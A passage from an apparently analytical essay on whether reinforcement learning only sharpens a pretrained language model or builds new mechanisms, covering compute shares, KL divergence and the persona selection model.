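The share also depends on whether one counts calculations or money. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs are based on the assumption that hardware reaches 15% to 35% of its peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the time goes to generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who used the same number of calculations for each stage would spend about two-thirds of the money on reinforcement learning.

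Even an exact share would not show how far training had moved the model from its base. Most of the computing goes into generating runs, and the number of runs is a poor measure of how much they change the parameters. If a developer scored only final results, a trillion tokens spent on tasks that the model never solves could teach it nothing. Longer runs use more computing for each update, and a larger learning rate moves the model further for the same amount of computing. But a short period of training that raised the success rate of every step from 95% to 99% would greatly improve results on long tasks.

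A more direct measure is the KL divergence between the trained and base models. In the compounding example, the change in each step's probability of success contributes 0.025 nats per step, or about 12 nats over 500 steps. This counts only success and failure, while a real measurement would also include every change of wording. Outsiders would learn much more from a developer's report of both the divergence and the success rates at several task lengths than from the share of computing.

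The base model still matters when reinforcement learning is heavy. Rush reports that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning. This result fits the sharpening hypothesis, but it also fits the view that reinforcement learning builds new skills from parts that pretraining supplied.

### From similar outputs to similar mechanisms

Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from comparing output probabilities. The trained model's tokens are usually among the base model's top choices, and its responses often have typical probabilities under the base model. But different computations can produce the same outputs, so this evidence does not establish that training leaves the base model's internal computation intact and only changes how often the model uses each part of it. For example, a program that looks up 17 × 24 in a table and one that multiplies the numbers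 both return 408. A test could distinguish the two programs only if it included products missing from the table.

A language model could change in the same way. Suppose a base model usually predicts the next line of a proof by its similarity to proofs it has seen, and training teaches it to check whether the line follows from the earlier ones. On routine proofs, both methods predict the same lines, so the probabilities barely change. They differ only where the familiar line is wrong. These cases may be a small share of all tokens but still determine whether a 500-step task succeeds.

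Large differences in output do not show that training created a new mechanism. Zhang, Lu and colleagues raised a base model's accuracy on the AIME by changing only the opening word of each response. Evidence about mechanisms has to come from inside the network. For example, a researcher could copy activations from the trained model into the base model at chosen points and see whether the base model then behaves like the trained one.

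This inference matters for accounts of how AI systems get their character, such as the persona selection model. On this account, a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer and character, and later training mostly selects one of them. The account doesn't depend on the sharpening experiments, but anyone who cites them as support has to assume that familiar outputs come from a familiar persona. If training had instead built a new mechanism that produced similar text in ordinary situations, we might not be able to predict the model's behaviour in unusual situations from what we know about the personas in the pretraining data.

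The reweighting formula shows what selection alone can do. Write the base model as a mixture of personas,

π_base(y|x) = Σ w_c · π_c(y|x)

where w_c is the weight of persona c. If training changes only the weights, the success rate on a task can never exceed that of the best persona. Suppose a careful persona solves a problem 20% of the time and a careless one 2% of the time, with equal weights. The base model then succeeds 11% of the time, and selection can raise this to 20% at most. Exact reweighting by a 0/1 reward can go much higher, because it also favours correct responses within each persona. A trained model that succeeds 60% of the time must therefore have changed at least one of the personas.

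A defender of the account could reply that the base model also contains a rarer, more capable persona. This hypothesis is reasonable if someone can find a prompt that elicits that persona and measure how well it performs. Without such a prompt, a defender can always postulate another persona to match whatever training achieved, and the claim becomes as empty as the one about literal support. The account may also be right about character but wrong about skill, since a model could keep the manner of a persona from its pretraining data while learning to complete tasks that every such persona would fail.
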